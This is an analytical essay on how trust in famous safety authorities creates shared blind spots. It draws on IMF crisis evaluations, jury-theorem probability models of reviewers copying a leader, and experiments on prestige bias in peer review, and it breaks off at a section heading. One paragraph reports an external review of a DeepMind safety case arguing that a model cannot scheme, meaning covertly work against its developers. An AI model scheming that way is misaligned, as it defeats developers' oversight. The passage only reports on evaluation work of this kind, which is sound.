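# How Trust in Celebrated Safety Authorities Can Create Shared Blind Spots

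## What it means to trust a safety authority, and the argument to be tested

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them when trouble is building. It gave few clear warnings before the global financial crisis that began in 2007, according to its own watchdog, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011). The office wrote that one reason was that staff were "sometimes in awe of" the officials they monitored in rich countries, including central bankers.

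Those officials were a safety authority for the IMF's staff, meaning a person or body whose word others rely on when judging whether something is safe. Regulators, testing laboratories and the heads of companies that make hazardous products also hold this position. A few become celebrated authorities, known well beyond the people able to check their work. Of the millions of people who could have named the chairman of the US Federal Reserve in 2005, very few could have audited a bank.

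Trusting an authority, in the sense Nguyen describes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, means relying on it and no longer asking whether it is reliable. Nguyen compares a walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes with the same walker on firm ground. She relies on the ground in both places, but in the field she tests every step, while on firm ground she trusts it and thinks about something else. This kind of trust comes in degrees, and a shock can suspend it for a while.

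Deference is adopting someone's conclusion because they hold it, without assessing the reasons oneself. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes people who defer because they think the other person knows better from people who go along because an office or a custom expects it. A junior inspector who signs a certificate on her manager's orders can still privately doubt it. The worry about celebrated authorities is mostly about people who defer because they think the authority knows better, and so no longer have doubts of their own.

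Independent scrutiny is checking by people who form their own judgment from the evidence before they adopt anyone's conclusion. Even a reviewer with no financial ties gives up some of her independence if she reads a famous expert's verdict before the evidence. Independent scrutiny also depends on freedom from outside pressure and the practical means to do the checking. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgment and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep doing so over time.

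Errors are correlated when one judge being wrong makes it more likely that the others are wrong too. For example, two smoke alarms that run on the same battery will both fail when it dies. The case that matters most for safety is a shared blind spot, a risk that most overseers miss at the same time for the same reason.

### Five premises

A 2022 online essay, *Dangers of deference*, contains most of the argument that trust in a celebrated authority creates shared blind spots. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

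1. Reputation draws more deference than the record supports.
2. People who defer check less.
3. Their errors then coincide with the authority's.
4. Coinciding errors do more harm than scattered ones.
5. People hold back the dissent that would expose the error.

The claim about reputation compares how much weight people give an authority's word with how often that authority has been right. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, explains why the two can differ. "Expert" can mean someone the public regards as an expert, or someone with a reliable record of being right. Status is easier to see than reliability, because checking a record takes some independent way of knowing the truth, and a person who has that is already close to being an expert. So people go by status, and they extend it to subjects where it wasn't earned. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, mentions a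 culture in which great turtle hunters get more of a hearing than others, though skill at hunting turtles is no guide to skill in public affairs. If fame tracked reliability closely enough, the claim about reputation would be false.

The claim that people who defer check less may look true by definition, since someone who defers on a question has not assessed the reasons. The substantive claim to be tested is that they also stop looking at related questions and at new evidence when it arrives. *Dangers of deference* offers a reason to expect this, because someone who is going to defer anyway has little use for further information and so seeks less of it. This isn't inevitable, since an overseer could accept an authority's verdict today and still schedule a new check for later.

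When people copy a conclusion, they also copy any error in it. Worsnip reports an exchange between two philosophers about this kind of copying. Alvin Goldman argued that a source that merely reflects another adds no evidence to it, and Jennifer Lackey replied that real experts almost always do some checking before they pass a view on. Lackey is surely right about most experts, so how far their errors coincide depends on how completely they copy.

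The harm premise assumes that safety often needs only one person to notice a danger. If ten overseers make different mistakes at different times, the other nine may catch each one, but nobody is left to catch a mistake that all ten make together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about people who work with AI tools, and singles out uncritical deference to a wrong output as the most dangerous case. If the authority is very good, though, a group that copies it will make fewer mistakes in total than a group of mediocre independent judges, but its members will all make them at once. Whether that is worse depends on how much more harm a danger does when everybody misses it, and on how likely shared and separate mistakes are.

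In this argument, dissent means disagreement stated to the body that decides, whether or not anyone publishes it. People may withhold it out of fear, or because they assume the famous expert must know something they don't. The premise that people withhold dissent explains why a blind spot would last. Even where most overseers defer, a few will not, and if those few speak up and are heard, the error may be short-lived.

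The argument does not depend equally on all five. Even if reputations were accurate and an authority fully deserved the deference it received, people who deferred to it would still share its errors, so there would still be some shared blind spots. The claim about reputation adds that people defer too much and could defer somewhat less with little loss.

### Four things that look the same

Overseers can all miss the same danger even if none of them was too impressed by an authority to question it. At least four other causes produce much the same record of failure, and each needs a different remedy.

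Overseers may share a mistake because they all had the same bad evidence. If a boiler's pressure gauge sticks at a safe reading, every inspector who relies on it will pass the boiler. Economists call this spurious herding. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which can lead many investors to sell shares at once without copying one another. In real herding, an investor would have invested without knowing what others chose, but drops the plan when she learns that they stayed out. Applying this test to a safety authority requires knowing each overseer's independent impression, meaning what she believed before hearing the authority speak. If she was already mistaken, the authority did not cause the mistake.

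Written records of first impressions seldom exist. The New York Fed (2015) noted that earlier empirical work had treated clusters of similar trades as herding, although a common reaction to public announcements could produce the same clusters. Where such records are missing, comparing cases can help. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF staff blamed missing data for much of the fund's silence (IMF, 2011), yet the fund had raised alarms about emerging markets where data were scarcer still. This suggests that missing data do not fully explain the silence. It does not show that awe was the cause, since staff may also have been less afraid to criticise small countries.

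Money is another possible explanation for overseers' mistakes. In the ordinary theory of regulatory capture, an agency serves the industry it regulates because its officials gain by it, through bribes, fees or the prospect of a better job. Kwak's example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator that was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and seemed to attract them by promising lax rules. Kwak contrasts this with "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's views because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Cultural capture overlaps heavily with intellectual capture, in which overseers adopt the outlook of those they oversee through admiration or shared training. If overseers with nothing to gain, such as retired officials and academics without industry income, made the same mistake, money is a poor explanation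 for theirs. It is a good explanation if leniency rose and fell with the fees.

In a close-knit team, the pressure to agree may come from inside. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word groupthink for the tendency of cohesive groups to leave their shared assumptions unchallenged. For example, eight engineers who trained together and have shared an office for ten years might all assume that a certain valve cannot fail, though none of them is famous and no outsider told them so. The IMF's staff complained that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation", fairly, since the word fits any unanimous group that turns out to be wrong. Groupthink differs from deference to an authority in how far the error spreads, because it should stop at the edge of the group. If teams that have never met make the same mistake and all cite the same person for it, that person's standing is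 the cause. Bringing in new members would then do little good if they admire the same figure.

Incompetence is another possible explanation. An overseer who cannot read a stress test will make mistakes without any outside influence, but they should be scattered. She should be as likely to miss a danger at an obscure firm as at an admired one. The cleanest check is to give the same people comparable files with the names removed and see whether their judgment improves. Even calling a judgment wrong requires some caution. Kwak observes that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, because policies only shift the odds. A football team that gambles on fourth down and fails may still have made the right call.

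Real cases mix these causes, which limits what history can prove. Kwak (2016) acknowledges in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on social influence are hard to find. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single cause, but they use tasks far simpler than supervising a bank. Testing the five premises therefore requires both historical and experimental evidence.

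### The case for deferring

Nguyen argues that because our capacities are limited, we have to stop questioning most of what we depend on. Worsnip describes a much more demanding "strong view", held by Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski among others, on which a layperson faced with identifiable experts should set her own judgment aside entirely. One argument for this view is that although an ideal thinker might give the experts' word great weight and her own reading of the evidence a little, real people overrate their own reading and so may do better to ignore it. Lackey objects that this view leaves laypeople no way to notice when an expert says something absurd. Worsnip thinks the objection has more force against deferring to a lone expert than against deferring to a broad consensus, a distinction that matters for trust in one celebrated figure.

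There is also evidence that checking for oneself can backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed 3,006 Americans news articles less than two days old, which professional fact-checkers were rating at the same time. Those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In a second experiment, participants judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that accepting expert testimony is a far more reliable route to truth than lay research on expert topics, though laypeople may still explore a subject to understand it better.

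This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the general public to check everything, but a weaker defence of overseers. Aslett and colleagues found the damage concentrated among people whose search engine returned poor sources, whereas a bank examiner has the bank's books in front of her and is paid to check them. But even a full-time examiner relies on others for nearly everything outside her specialty, so the reply partly applies to professionals too.

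The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Worsnip points out that the harms of deference may appear only when many people defer, and that it is controversial whether such harms give any one person a reason not to defer. Each overseer could be right to defer while the group loses its ability to notice a mistake. If so, a shared blind spot can form without anyone being careless, and telling individuals to think harder may be the wrong remedy. The practical question is then who should check for mistakes, and whether they do so before or after the authority has spoken.

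### Who holds this trust in AI

Four kinds of safety authority matter most in artificial intelligence. Company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speak publicly about the dangers of systems their firms build, and they know of results that outsiders have not seen. Prominent scientists, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, carry weight with governments and the press. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do on their own, can test systems that most people cannot. Several governments have set up testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and these institutes cooperate through an international network.

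The evaluators are less independent than they may look. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. In the three joint testing exercises that the government network has published, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the analysis, but there is no record that it ran a model. A joint report from ten institutes therefore represents fewer than ten separate checks.

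Outside review can still find problems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and Google DeepMind wrote one to show that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found "important gaps and shortcomings", which it attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. It also warned that publishing such criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

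## How following one authority makes a group's errors move together

Probability theory can be used to calculate how many independent opinions a panel's agreement is equivalent to. It can also be used to calculate how a group's accuracy changes when its members all listen to the same person, which explains how deference leads to a shared blind spot.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a result about groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Suppose that every member has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. Suppose also that the members are independent, so that learning that one of them is right leaves the others' chances unchanged. Then a larger group is more often right than a smaller one, and as the group grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty.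 (The theorem covers groups with an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three voters who are each right two times in three. The chance that all three are right is 8/27. The chance that two particular voters are right and the other is wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, and since any of the three could be the one who is wrong, the chance that exactly two are right is 12/27. The majority is therefore right 20 times in 27, or about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for a single voter. In general, if n voters are each right with probability p, the chance that exactly h of them are right is the number of ways of choosing h voters out of n, times p^h × (1−p)^(n−h). The chance that the majority is right is the sum of these values for every h above n/2. By Estlund's calculation, 10,000 voters who are each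 right only 51% of the time form a majority that is right 98% of the time.

The theorem also implies that if each member is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

Multiplying voters' chances together is valid only if the voters are independent, and real voters almost never are. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but they can still be wrong for the same reason. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. Most reasonable advisers will be wrong if the banks' published accounts make the banks look healthier than they are. The advisers will also be wrong together if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how the prices of certain credit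 derivatives move. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a replacement theorem that allows for such common causes, in which larger groups still do better than smaller ones but even a huge group can be wrong.

The original theorem requires voters to be independent and each to be right more than half the time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a "fundamental tension" between these conditions. If we look only at cases where the advisers all saw the same misleading accounts, their remaining errors may well be independent. But once the circumstances are fixed in enough detail to make voters independent, most voters will be wrong in some of those circumstances, such as a trial where an honest-seeming witness is lying. The second condition then fails. A group can therefore be good on average and still be reliably wrong in one kind of case, which for a group that follows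 a leader is when the leader is wrong.

### Nine reviewers and one leader

Suppose nine reviewers each judge whether a product is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, whether the product is safe or dangerous, and their errors are independent. The chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right are 0.1715, 0.2668, 0.2668, 0.1557 and 0.0404. These add up to 0.901, so the majority is right about 90% of the time.

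Now a leader who is right 80% of the time announces a verdict first. Each reviewer copies the leader on a random half of occasions and judges for herself, as before, on the other half. Deferring raises each reviewer's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75.

The majority's accuracy depends on whether the leader was right:

- When the leader is right (80% of occasions), a reviewer is right if she copies, or if she judges for herself and gets it right. That is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Nine reviewers at 85% give a majority that is right 99.4% of the time.
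- When the leader is wrong (20% of occasions), a reviewer is right only if she judges for herself and gets it right, which is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Nine reviewers at 35% give a majority that is right 17.2% of the time and wrong about 83% of the time.

Overall, the majority is right 0.8 × 0.994 + 0.2 × 0.172 = 0.83 of the time. Each reviewer's accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but the panel's fell from 90% to 83%. Nine independent reviewers at 75% would have been right 95% of the time, so the tendency to be wrong together lowers the panel's accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

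If the leader is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability 0.994q + 0.172(1−q). This exceeds the original 0.901 only when q is above about 0.887. This amount of copying therefore makes the majority more accurate only if the leader alone is roughly as accurate as the whole panel was without a leader.

The damage depends a lot on how much the reviewers copy. With the same 80% leader:

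| Share of occasions on which each reviewer copies | Each reviewer is right | Majority is right | Majority is wrong when the leader is wrong | All nine are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 90% | 10% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 25% | 72.5% | 89% | 44% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50% | 75% | 83% | 83% | 1 in 240 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 80% | 99% | 1 in 28 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 1 in 5 |

Copying a quarter of the time reduces the majority's accuracy very little. The last column, the chance that nobody notices a danger, may matter more for safety, because one person noticing is often enough. Copying half the time makes that chance about 200 times higher. The leader would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time for copying half the time not to raise it.

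Independence also has a drawback. If nine independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, at least one of them will object to a safe product 96% of the time. Such a panel can't give each member a veto, so it can treat a lone objection only as a reason to look again.

A leader can also make the panel more accurate, which the example leaves out. Suppose all nine reviewers judge for themselves, and the leader's verdict then counts as two extra votes, making eleven in all. When the leader is right, at least four of the nine reviewers need to be right, which happens 97.5% of the time. When the leader is wrong, at least six must be right, which happens 73% of the time. Overall, the panel is right about 93% of the time, more often than without a leader. The leader's knowledge makes the panel less accurate only when reviewers use it in place of their own judgment, because the panel then loses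 the evidence they would have contributed.

All of these figures assume that the leader's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers' own, which favors independent reviewers. If the cases the leader gets wrong are hard for everybody, reviewers who judged those cases for themselves would be right less than 70% of the time, and a group of independent reviewers would get fewer of them right.

### How many opinions nine reviewers are worth

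There is a simple formula for the loss when reviewers give numbers, such as an estimated failure rate, and somebody averages them. Suppose the n estimates are all equally accurate, are right on average, and have errors with the same correlation r between any two of them. (A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's error gives no information about another's, and 1 means that they always err by the same amount.) If a single estimate has variance v, the average of all n has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n−1)r). The average of k independent estimates has variance v/k. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

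k = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Nine reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6 independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers helps little, because the number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 that limit is 3.33, and a hundred reviewers are worth about 3.26 independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. Their result surprised people enough that a later paper in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), explained the intuition by examining how much one more correlated expert adds. In the example above, the ninth reviewer adds about 0.07 of an independent opinion.

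The formula is for averages, but it is roughly right for votes too. In the example with the 80% leader and half-time copying, two reviewers are both right 60.25% of the time, compared with 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% if they were independent. Dividing the difference by 0.75 × 0.25 gives a correlation of about 0.21. With that correlation, the formula makes the nine reviewers equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. A majority of three independent reviewers, each right 75% of the time, is right 84% of the time, close to the panel's actual 83%.

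In practice nobody knows r, because estimating it takes a record of many past errors, and serious safety errors are hopefully rare. The same difficulty arises for computer programs and AI models that tend to fail on the same inputs.

### What the opinion-leader models assume

In this literature, an opinion leader is a person whose view others copy with some probability. *13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, includes an early model of this kind, in which the chance of voting with the leader is a parameter. According to Estlund, the voters in this model are no better or worse than their leader, and copying can drastically reduce the group's accuracy.

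*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced the model that later authors mostly build on. Each voter follows the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes on her own judgment, and the leader is again exactly as good as the voters. That assumption somewhat favors the conclusion that following a leader hurts the group, because copying an equal can't make anyone more accurate and only adds correlation. If the leader of the nine reviewers were right only 70% of the time, copying the leader half the time would leave each reviewer at 70% but lower the majority's accuracy from 90% to 75%.

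Goodin and Spiekermann later dropped this assumption and let the leader be better or worse than the voters, as in the worked example. They also found how much copying a large group can do and still outvote a mistaken leader. When the leader is wrong, a voter who copies with probability c and is otherwise right with probability p is right with probability (1−c)p. A large enough group will outvote the leader's mistake if this is above one half, and will repeat it if this is below one half. The limit on copying is therefore c = 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 29% for reviewers who are right 70% of the time and 9% for those who are right 55% of the time. Above the limit, adding people to a large panel makes it less accurate. A panel of 101 reviewers who copy half the time is right almost exactly 80% of the time, the same as the leader, because its majority nearly always matches the leader's answer.

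Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, proved a general version of this limit. It allows more than two options, voters of unequal ability and even some malicious voters, as long as voters on average favour the correct option. Below the limit, a large enough group succeeds however bad the leader is. Their formula gives a group size that is certain to be enough. For two options and voters who are right 70% of the time, it guarantees 95% accuracy with 38 voters if nobody copies and 417 if each copies a fifth of the time. Smaller groups may do as well, but no safety panel has 417 members, so the limit is less reassuring for real panels than it looks.

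Estlund's paper is the main challenge to the idea that following a leader must make a group's errors move together. He gives an example with a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and that chance is still 60% when the other voter is right. The voters are therefore independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires, even though both lean towards the same leader. In Estlund's comparison, each would have been right only 55% of the time if they had ignored the leader, so deference makes each voter, and therefore the group, more accurate in this example.

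This is possible because the voters choose well when to defer. Estlund contrasts two readers who follow a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten. One disagrees more or less at random, which he calls blind partial deference. The other can spot the paper's blind spots and the commercial pressures on it, so her disagreements tend to fall where the paper is wrong. Blind partial deference destroys independence except in special cases, such as when the leader is infallible. The second reader's kind of deference can preserve independence if she is good enough at choosing. As long as everyone is right more than half the time, Estlund's rule is that voters must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader. The nine reviewers fail this test, because a reviewer who copies half the time agrees with the leader 81% of the time and is right only 75% of the time.

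Estlund assumes a yes-or-no question, voters of equal ability and a leader who does not vote, and he leaves open whether such cases are likely in real life. There is reason to think they are rare. He offers another example to show that two voters can be independent overall and also independent both when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong, but its figures are slightly off. In that example the leader is wrong 20% of the time, and each voter is right in half of those cases. Independence in those cases would require both voters to be right on 5% of all occasions, but the example gives 4.75%.

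The gap is small, but no choice of numbers can close it. If voters are right more often when the leader is right, then learning that one voter is right makes it more likely that the leader was right, and so that the other voter is right too. Voters can cancel this effect only by disagreeing with each other more than chance would predict once they know the leader's verdict. Ordinary followers have no reason to do this, but a panel might partly achieve it by, for example, having each reviewer re-examine the leader's verdict on a different set of cases.

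Cato and Inoue (2022), of the University of Tokyo, argue in *Are good leaders truly good?* that a reliable leader can harm a group more than an unreliable one, because people listen to the reliable one. In their main model, voters are perfectly rational and know exactly how accurate they and the leader are. Each voter has some private evidence, hears the leader, and goes with whichever is more accurate. If the leader is worse than the voters, they all ignore the leader, and a large group is almost always right. If the leader is even slightly better, they all copy the leader, and the group is right exactly as often as the leader is, no matter how many people vote. Each of the nine 70% reviewers would maximize her own accuracy by following an 80% leader, but the panel's accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%.

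Cato and Inoue know that real voters aren't like this, so they also try a model in which people merely copy better leaders more often. Voters are right 55% of the time on their own. The better leader is right 80% of the time and voters copy them 20% of the time, while the worse leader is right 60% of the time and voters copy them 5% of the time. The 20% copying rate is above the 9% limit and the 5% rate is below it. As the group grows, its accuracy therefore stays near 80% under the better leader but approaches 100% under the worse one.

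This striking result applies mostly to electorates. With nine voters and the same numbers, the good leader's group is right 72% of the time and the bad leader's group 63%. The bad leader's group only pulls ahead at around a hundred voters. Cato and Inoue note that group size can change which leader is better. For a small panel, whether a good leader helps depends on how often the members are right on their own. Nine people who are barely better than a coin toss gain from a good leader, but nine who are right 70% of the time do worse if they copy that leader half the time. Expert oversight bodies are presumably more like the second group, at least on questions within their field. On questions outside it, they may be more like the first, and then the case for deferring is strong.

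Both of Cato and Inoue's models also assume that voters know how good the leader is, or at least respond to the leader's real quality. If fame makes a leader seem more reliable than they are, people will copy a mediocre leader as heavily as a good one. Their errors will then be correlated, without the better individual judgment that was supposed to make up for it.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that large groups with correlated errors still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters (how far their errors move together) becomes small as the group grows. Neighbours can influence one another a good deal without breaking this condition, provided nobody is too influential. Heavy copying of one famous figure breaks it, because every pair of voters then shares an influence, however large the group gets. For the same reason, several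 leaders who make different mistakes do less harm than one. Correlation can also build up without a leader through informational cascades, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence because earlier choices seem to outweigh it.

### Should experts defer to one another?

Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts who judge for themselves help everyone else, because their agreement is better evidence than the agreement of experts who defer. He does not claim that thinking for themselves makes experts individually more reliable, and he is willing to grant Zagzebski's argument that it is inconsistent to trust oneself more than others who are equally well placed. A reviewer might therefore become more accurate by copying a better expert, but her agreement would then be weaker evidence for others.

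Dellsén avoids the apparent conflict by separating what an expert believes from what she puts forward as her expert opinion. A doctor asked for a second opinion may know the first doctor's diagnosis, and it may reasonably affect what she believes. But the patient wants her assessment of the symptoms and test results alone, and she can give that without being dishonest. Jurors do something similar when they disregard hearsay in reaching a verdict. An expert is autonomous in Dellsén's sense if other experts' opinions do not directly influence the opinion she gives, even if she privately gives those opinions full weight. She can also be persuaded by a colleague's evidence or arguments and remain autonomous, because she still makes up her own mind.

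He offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth. Take two groups of experts who consider the same hypothesis, one more autonomous than the other. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the hypothesis is true, given that a whole group accepts it, is

P(true | all accept) = P(all accept | true) × P(true) / P(all accept)

Dellsén assumes that each expert in one group is as likely to accept the hypothesis as her counterpart in the other, and that both groups are equally likely to agree on it if it is true. The less autonomous experts tend to accept or reject together, so P(all accept) is higher for them. The fraction therefore has a larger denominator for their group and the same numerator for both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

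Dellsén says other considerations can outweigh this value of autonomy. Autonomous experts will probably agree less often and more slowly, and a quick consensus is sometimes worth more than their autonomy.

The proof's algebra is correct, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, published in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, argues that one of its assumptions already decides the question. The proof assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree when the hypothesis is true, which Wright calls "equal agreement on truth". Dellsén presents this as a way of making sure that neither group is simply more expert. But less autonomous experts agree more often in general, so if they don't agree more often on truths, all of their extra agreement has to be on falsehoods.

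A dependent group's agreement can be more or less reliable than an autonomous group's, depending on whether its extra agreement falls on true or false hypotheses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the autonomous group unanimously accepts a hypothesis 30% of the time and the dependent group 40% of the time. If both unanimously accept a true hypothesis 25% of the time, the autonomous group accepts a false one 5% of the time and the dependent group 15%. The hypothesis is then true 83% of the time when the autonomous experts agree and 63% when the dependent ones do. If instead both accept a false hypothesis 5% of the time, the dependent group accepts a true one 35% of the time, and its agreement is right 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the autonomous group. We can't tell from probabilistic dependence alone which assumption to make.

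When Wright put this to him, Dellsén replied that he was comparing only groups that had already agreed, so it didn't matter whether dependent groups tend to agree sooner. Wright answers that the assumption still makes the dependent group unreliable from the start. He argues that if both groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on falsehoods, the result reverses, even for groups that have already agreed.

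Wright seems to be right about the proof, but Dellsén's conclusion can survive if someone specifies how the dependence arises. When the nine reviewers are independent, they are unanimously right 4% of the time and unanimously wrong about 0.002% of the time. When they copy the leader half the time, those figures rise to 18.5% and 0.4%. Copying makes them agree more on both truths and falsehoods, so neither version of the equal-agreement assumption holds. But false agreement grows by a much larger factor. A unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 2,000 times when the reviewers are independent and about once in 46 when they copy, so an outsider who sees nine signatures should want to know whether the reviewers copied the leader.

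Wright's argument for autonomy relies on a claim he calls critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group that examines a hypothesis from more relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error. In his example, two experts, Iris and Jill, have different skills and background knowledge. If Iris accepts a hypothesis simply because Jill does, she never applies her own skills and knowledge to it, and an objection that she could have seen but Jill could not may go unnoticed.

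This supports a more modest conclusion than Dellsén's. Wright concludes that less autonomous groups are more likely to end up agreeing on something false. Any given agreement among them isn't necessarily less trustworthy, because they may also agree more often on truths. It is less trustworthy only if autonomy reduces false agreement by a larger proportion than it reduces agreement overall, which Wright thinks plausible for genuine experts. He also admits that critical triangulation, a testable assumption about how people behave, may not operate in every case, and that other mechanisms may have the opposite effect.

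One consequence of Wright's version, which the pure probability models miss, is that influence between experts isn't always bad. Jill may explain to Iris why a rival hypothesis cannot be true, using facts that Iris already knew but had not put together. Their opinions are then correlated, and the pair is more reliable than before. So it matters a great deal whether others receive a trusted safety authority's reasons or only its verdict, because an overseer who works through a published argument can find flaws in it.

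Independent judgment also adds little when people think alike. Wright likens ten identical experts who each decide alone to one person checking the same evidence ten times. He compares a panel of three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve with a panel of one Fed macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist. He expects the mixed panel to accept fewer mistaken claims about a policy's long-term effect on unemployment, though he concedes that the comparison gets harder if the three macroeconomists trained at different universities and use different models.

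## Whether fame is a good guide to reliability

Real overseers rarely have a record of a leader's past judgments and how they turned out, so they have to estimate how reliable the leader is. The first premise is that fame makes these estimates too high.

### How experts rate one another

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well specialists predict their colleagues' performance on factual questions. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people working in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants briefly described their training and experience to one another, then privately scored everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the subject. Finally, they answered five to ten such questions, to which the organisers knew the answers.

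The participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. They gave higher scores to people with more years of experience, and in every workshop the scores people gave themselves correlated strongly with the scores they got from others (0.68 to 0.94). This held even where most of them had met only that day. But status correlated only weakly with accuracy in every workshop, and the correlation was never statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

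That is a little too strong for their data. With 13 to 25 people in each workshop, even a fairly useful signal would usually fail a significance test. After the groups had discussed the questions and answered again, the better-regarded experts came closer to the truth in five of the six workshops, although in one of those five the difference was negligible. Combining all six workshops, weighted by size, gives a positive correlation of about 0.18 between status and accuracy, which just misses significance. If that figure is right, status accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy among experts.

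### One manuscript under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, changed only the author's name shown on a paper. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, had written the finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations and Inoua had 42. They submitted the paper to a finance journal, whose editor, one of the experimenters, invited about 3,300 researchers to review it.

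For the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers who accepted then received the manuscript with Smith's name on it, with Inoua's name, or with no name. Since they had agreed before knowing whose paper it was, the groups should have differed only in the name they saw. They sent in 313 reports, with these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
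|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

This matters for publication because the journal eventually publishes 93% of the papers it sends back for revision after the first round. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, though both were the same in every copy. Reviewers with more citations were no less affected than others. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, since Smith would never learn who had written which report. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers' good opinion of Smith's earlier work led them to judge the new paper more favorably, which psychologists call a halo effect.

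An author's record is some evidence about new work, so it was reasonable for the reviewers to give it some weight. Nobody knows how good the paper was, so the experiment can't show exactly how much weight would have been too much. But the editor already knew who the authors were and wanted the reviewers' opinion of the manuscript. If three reviewers each raise their verdict because of Smith's reputation, and the editor also takes it into account, his reputation counts four times.

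Fame also affected whether reviewers agreed to review the paper. In another group in the experiment, whose invitations named the author, 38.5% of those who replied agreed when the email named Smith, the famous author, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. The reviewers who agreed were then easier on Smith.

The experiment used one paper, one laureate and one field, and other kinds of prestige seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varied the prestige of the authors' country and university, and found only weak signs that either mattered. A personal reputation may be more impressive than an employer's. Records from 71 computer-science conferences are consistent with this. According to *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*,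 newcomers to a conference have fewer papers accepted than expected where reviewers can see the authors' names. But that comparison isn't randomised, so the conferences may differ in other ways.

### Famous forecasters

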